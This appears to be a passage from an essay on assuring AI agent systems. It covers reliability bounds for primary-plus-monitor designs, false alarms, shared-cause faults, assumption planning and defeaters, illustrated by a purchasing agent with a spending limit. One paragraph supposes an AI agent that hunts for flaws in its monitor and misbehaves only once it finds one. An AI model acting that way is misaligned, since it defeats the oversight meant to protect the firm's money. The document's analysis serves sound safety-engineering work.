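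The chances in the first five rows still add up to 5%, but the most likely of these failures is far from the most expensive. The last row contributes more than all the others combined, although the proof doesn't depend on it. At 1,000 pounds a day, a fraudulent supplier could empty the account in 20 days. The firm would therefore gain more from a list of approved suppliers than from a better compiler.

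Dewar also ranks assumptions roughly by importance times probability, but warns against dropping unlikely ones too early. For US Army planners, for example, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe would once have been an obvious one to drop.

### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Backups change how the probability of failure is calculated, because several things then have to fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a case that arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor alone.

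If two ordinary systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to conclude that both fail together on one in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each system fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, but even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

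of all demands, which is 100 times as many as the multiplication suggested.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when the backup is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters. Let *p*_A be the probability that the primary fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The whole system can fail only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect. The backup is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't make this demand more likely to defeat the primary. Hence

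probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *p*_A = 0.001 and *p*_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary does.

The result holds only if the backup can make the system safe without the primary's help and the two share very little machinery. "Perfect" must also mean free of dangerous failures. A valid proof is not enough to establish this, because its specification may be wrong. Finally, the demands must be random in the sense that the primary's failures are unrelated to the backup's flaws. This last condition is doubtful for a capable AI agent. If the agent searches for flaws in its monitor and misbehaves only after finding one, its failures happen only when the monitor is imperfect. The only safe bound is then *p*_B, or one in 100.

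Even when the conditions hold, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support a *p*_A as low as about one in 10,000, while *p*_B is a judgement based on proofs, tests and the simplicity of the design. They quote a rule for combining such judgements: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

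### When the monitor intervenes needlessly

A monitor can also do harm by raising a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk of a monitored system as

cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures + cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms.

Suppose that without a monitor the agent would exceed its limit ten times a year, costing 1,000 pounds each time, and that there is a 1% chance the monitor is imperfect. The monitor cuts the expected loss from 10,000 pounds a year to at most 100. If it also stops the agent needlessly once a month, and each stop costs 50 pounds of the office manager's time, the false alarms cost 600 pounds a year. The monitor is still worth having, but the firm should now work on reducing the false alarms.

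On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and rolling that fast, so the software triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The software did what its designers had specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a nearly perfect monitor is of little use if the condition it checks is a poor sign of the danger.

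Efforts to avoid false alarms can also disable a backup. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system did not use its readings unless both computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the aircraft rated a computer as healthy when it could not send commands.

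### Shared causes

Littlewood and Rushby allow for such failures by adding a term *C*, the probability of a fault that affects both parts:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible value of *C* for a well-designed system. With the earlier figures, the total is 0.00001 + 0.00001, or two in 100,000. Lowering both *p*_A and *p*_B to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

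*C* may be much larger for software that AI writes. Suppose the firm has one language model write the gate, its specification and its monitor, and the model writes all three as if the 1,000-pound limit excluded sales tax. The gate and the specification count payments before tax, and the monitor subtracts tax from the bank's figures. The proof succeeds and the monitor never raises an alarm, but with tax at 20% the agent can spend 1,200 pounds a day. If the chance of such an error is 1%, *C* is 1,000 times the product of 0.001 and 0.01, so multiplying the failure rates of the gate and the monitor would give a figure that is far too low.

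Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to multiply the failure probabilities of AI components as if their failures were independent, even when different teams build them. Testing can't feasibly confirm independence, and some situations are hard for every system. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set included such a case.

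The best protection is a different kind of check. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. The firm's owner could write down a few example payments, including tax, before seeing any code. Asking a second language model to write the monitor may also help, but probably less, because the two models may have learned the same misreading from similar text.

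### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

Dewar recommends three kinds of response to an assumption that is important and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. People planning a picnic can't shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors before it rains.

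In another example, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet supplies. Shell's planners identified Soviet politicians and economists, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise would signal an opening to the West. They hedged by reducing the platform's cost and not paying high prices for other oil companies. Shell also began research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell for more, to protect itself against falling oil prices. Dewar counts this research as a shaping action.

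The firm could treat its assumption about the bank's reporting in the same way. A signpost would be a rise in the usual delay from 30 to 90 seconds, or an announcement that the bank is replacing its interface. A contract that requires two-minute reporting would be a shaping action. As a hedge, the firm could keep less money in the account and give the office manager another way to pay urgent invoices.

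To decide which actions can wait, Dewar asks how soon the assumption may fail, how well people can foresee the failure, and how long the response takes. If the bank gives 30 days' notice of a new interface and the firm needs five days to adapt, the firm can wait for the notice. A clock reset comes without warning, and the agent could overspend before anyone responded, so the firm should deal with it in advance, for example by giving the gate a timer that nobody can reset. The statistical monitor for the drone's wind model needs seven faults to raise an alarm, which makes it a poor signpost when each fault destroys a drone.

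### Recording doubts

The firm can rate only the failures that somebody has thought of, and the people who built a system may not be the best at finding them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, and proposes searching deliberately for "defeaters", which are doubts or objections that could undermine a safety case. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building such cases from claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence in a case by its logic, probabilities, response to challenges and remaining risks.

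*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater, which are easy to illustrate with the purchasing agent:

- **Rebutting defeaters** give a reason why a claim may be false. "The supplies account already has a direct debit that bypasses the gate."
- **Undermining defeaters** question the evidence. "We measured the bank's delay only on quiet mornings."
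- **Undercutting defeaters** question the step from evidence to claim. "The file on the server matches version 2.3, but the server may still be running an older version that it loaded last week."

The team then investigates each doubt. It may refute the doubt with evidence, confirm it and change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual risk after judging how likely and how serious it is. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the finished case to record the defeaters it has answered, so later readers can see which doubts the team considered.

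Under these rules, an open doubt has a stronger effect than it does in the sum of probabilities. As Barrett and colleagues explain, until the team resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. The firm would have to check the account for the possible direct debit instead of just adding 1% to its total.

When there are many open doubts, Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the argument's logic, then take those that might force a major redesign. They rank the rest by a score, which is the probability that the doubt is correct plus its effect on overall confidence, divided by the effort of investigating it. In their example, the doubt about whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt about whether managers under commercial pressure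 would take the model offline scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The effects on confidence are so small that they barely influence the score. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how far the ranking depends on the weights they choose. They also recommend that some of the people challenging the argument come from outside the company.

### Assuring the system instead of the AI

A safety case can cover the learned model alone or the whole system around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that it should cover the whole system, with the goal of "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Engineers can assure conventional software because they know how it works, but nobody understands a large learned model that well. Further training suppresses many of a language model's bad outputs but can't remove a huge number of individually rare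 defects, and the paper calls aligning opaque models an intractable problem. The possible harms also depend on what the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the model as an untrusted component, check it from outside, and add further layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident.

This approach works well when a conventional program can do the checking. In their longer 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, which an ordinary navigation system can check. A self-driving car is harder, because its guard has to recognize pedestrians and probably needs machine learning to do so. Sometimes the designers can change the task instead, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own track, where it doesn't need sophisticated perception. Similarly,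 the firm could restrict its agent to approved suppliers so that it doesn't need a second model to evaluate new ones.

The approach is weakest for agents that do research or write to customers. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct results are hard to specify for such work, and that the monitor will probably need AI too. Their advice to stop trying to align models also seems too strong. In the formula *p*_A × *p*_B, halving the model's failure rate reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that the monitor is imperfect. When the monitor is also a fallible AI, improving the model's behavior may be easier than improving the monitor.

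In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also thought existential threats from AI were remote, because the technology seemed to them far from real intelligence. Rapid progress since then makes that view a poor basis for planning, but their argument for external checks doesn't depend on it.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Nobody has failure rates for events that have never happened. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example, a developer can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But the monitoring might miss the attack, and to judge how serious that possibility is, the developer has to estimate the harm from the same unimagined attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting particular harms.

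Operating experience provides some evidence, but not about very rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. Commercial aircraft need a critical failure rate of about one in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. With added confidence from design analysis and proof, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction for about 10*n*. But that confidence comes from understanding how the system works, and people lack that understanding of learned models.

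Barrett and colleagues tried to make expert estimates more transparent by having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and a panel of similar models may all make the same mistake.

Rough guesses can still show which risks to reduce first. Suppose the firm can say only that each of its five load-bearing assumptions has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of failing in a year. The bound on total risk is then between 0.5% and 25%, which is too wide for the owner to judge how safe the agent is. But at either end of that range, eliminating a proved risk of one in a million lowers the bound by only 0.0001 percentage points, so the firm should work on the assumptions first. Likewise, the mismatch with the owner's wishes stays at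 the top of the table as long as its probability is above 1.5%.

Littlewood and Rushby report that assessors in the UK commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the argument. The firm could adopt a similar rule and enter at least 0.1% a year for every assumption, so that nobody can make the total reassuring just by choosing very small guesses.
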